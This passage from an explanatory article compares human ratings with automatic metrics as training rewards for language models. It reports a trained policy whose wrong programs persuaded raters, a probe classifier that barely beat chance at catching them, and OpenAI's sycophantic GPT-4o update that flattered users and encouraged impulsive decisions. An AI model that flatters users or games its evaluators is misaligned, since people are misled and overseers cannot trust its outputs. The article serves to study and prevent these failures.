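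Another possible remedy is to have a second model write critiques that point raters to likely errors. Wen and colleagues cite several studies of this and related help, but note that most had not tested it on errors that mislead people. Saunders and colleagues' 2022 OpenAI study of self-critiquing models was an exception. Critiques that help raters catch ordinary mistakes may not help much with persuasive ones, so each kind of mistake needs its own test.

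Wen and colleagues tested one automatic remedy, a classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. In earlier research, this kind of classifier had distinguished bad programs from good ones almost perfectly when the model was deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than chance on programs from the policy that Wen and colleagues trained.

### Flattery and thumbs-up ratings

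Hired raters judge answers to other people's questions, but users often rate answers about themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

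OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's use of memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. This was an early assessment by the company responsible, and it includes no test of the same update without the ratings, so their role is plausible but unproven.

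How OpenAI's checks failed is better documented. The new model did well in automatic tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users liked it. The user trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had been used as a reward, so they could not expose a fault in the ratings.

OpenAI promised to test specifically for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to expert testers, and block a release over such problems even when user trials look good. It published no measurement of how well these changes work. Sycophancy persists in the industry. Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, in a passage Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026. In the quoted passage, Anthropic didn't attribute this to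 any particular kind of training data.

### When would an automatic metric be safer?

Metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU don't reward confidence or flattery in themselves, but they do give higher scores to text that matches the style of their references. Whether they would be safer training targets than human ratings depends on which fault is the concern.

Training on ROUGE does not by itself keep summaries short. When Paulus and colleagues trained a model on ROUGE-2, its summaries ran to the maximum length. A fixed limit, like the 48 tokens in the 2020 experiment, works whether the reward comes from ROUGE or human feedback.

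Word overlap is poor at detecting unjustified confidence. If the reference is "the drug may help", the claim "the drug will help" shares three of its four words and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.75. The accuracy of Chang and colleagues' BLEU-trained model suggests that word overlap is better at detecting wrong names and numbers. For summaries, an entailment classifier can compare each claim with the source, which the hurried raters in Hosking's experiment apparently did not do.

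The safest way to guard against persuasive errors is to base the reward on a complete check of the answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only true correctness, accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the other rewards. An automatic check offers little protection if it covers no more than a hurried person would. The reward for programs in their main experiment was also automatic, but it ran only two easy tests, and the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 points.

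A reference written in advance doesn't change to suit the user's mood, which could help limit flattery. But word overlap is a poor measure of personal advice, and references from a model trained on user ratings might also flatter. For such advice, careful human judgement would be a better training target than a metric, and a specific test for sycophancy would be a more useful check before release.

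Human raters are better than a metric at catching faults that any reader would notice immediately, such as the broken sentences that ROUGE scored highly. Raters are least reliable when finding an error takes more time or knowledge than they have, as with a false statistic in a long article or a program that fails on unusual inputs.
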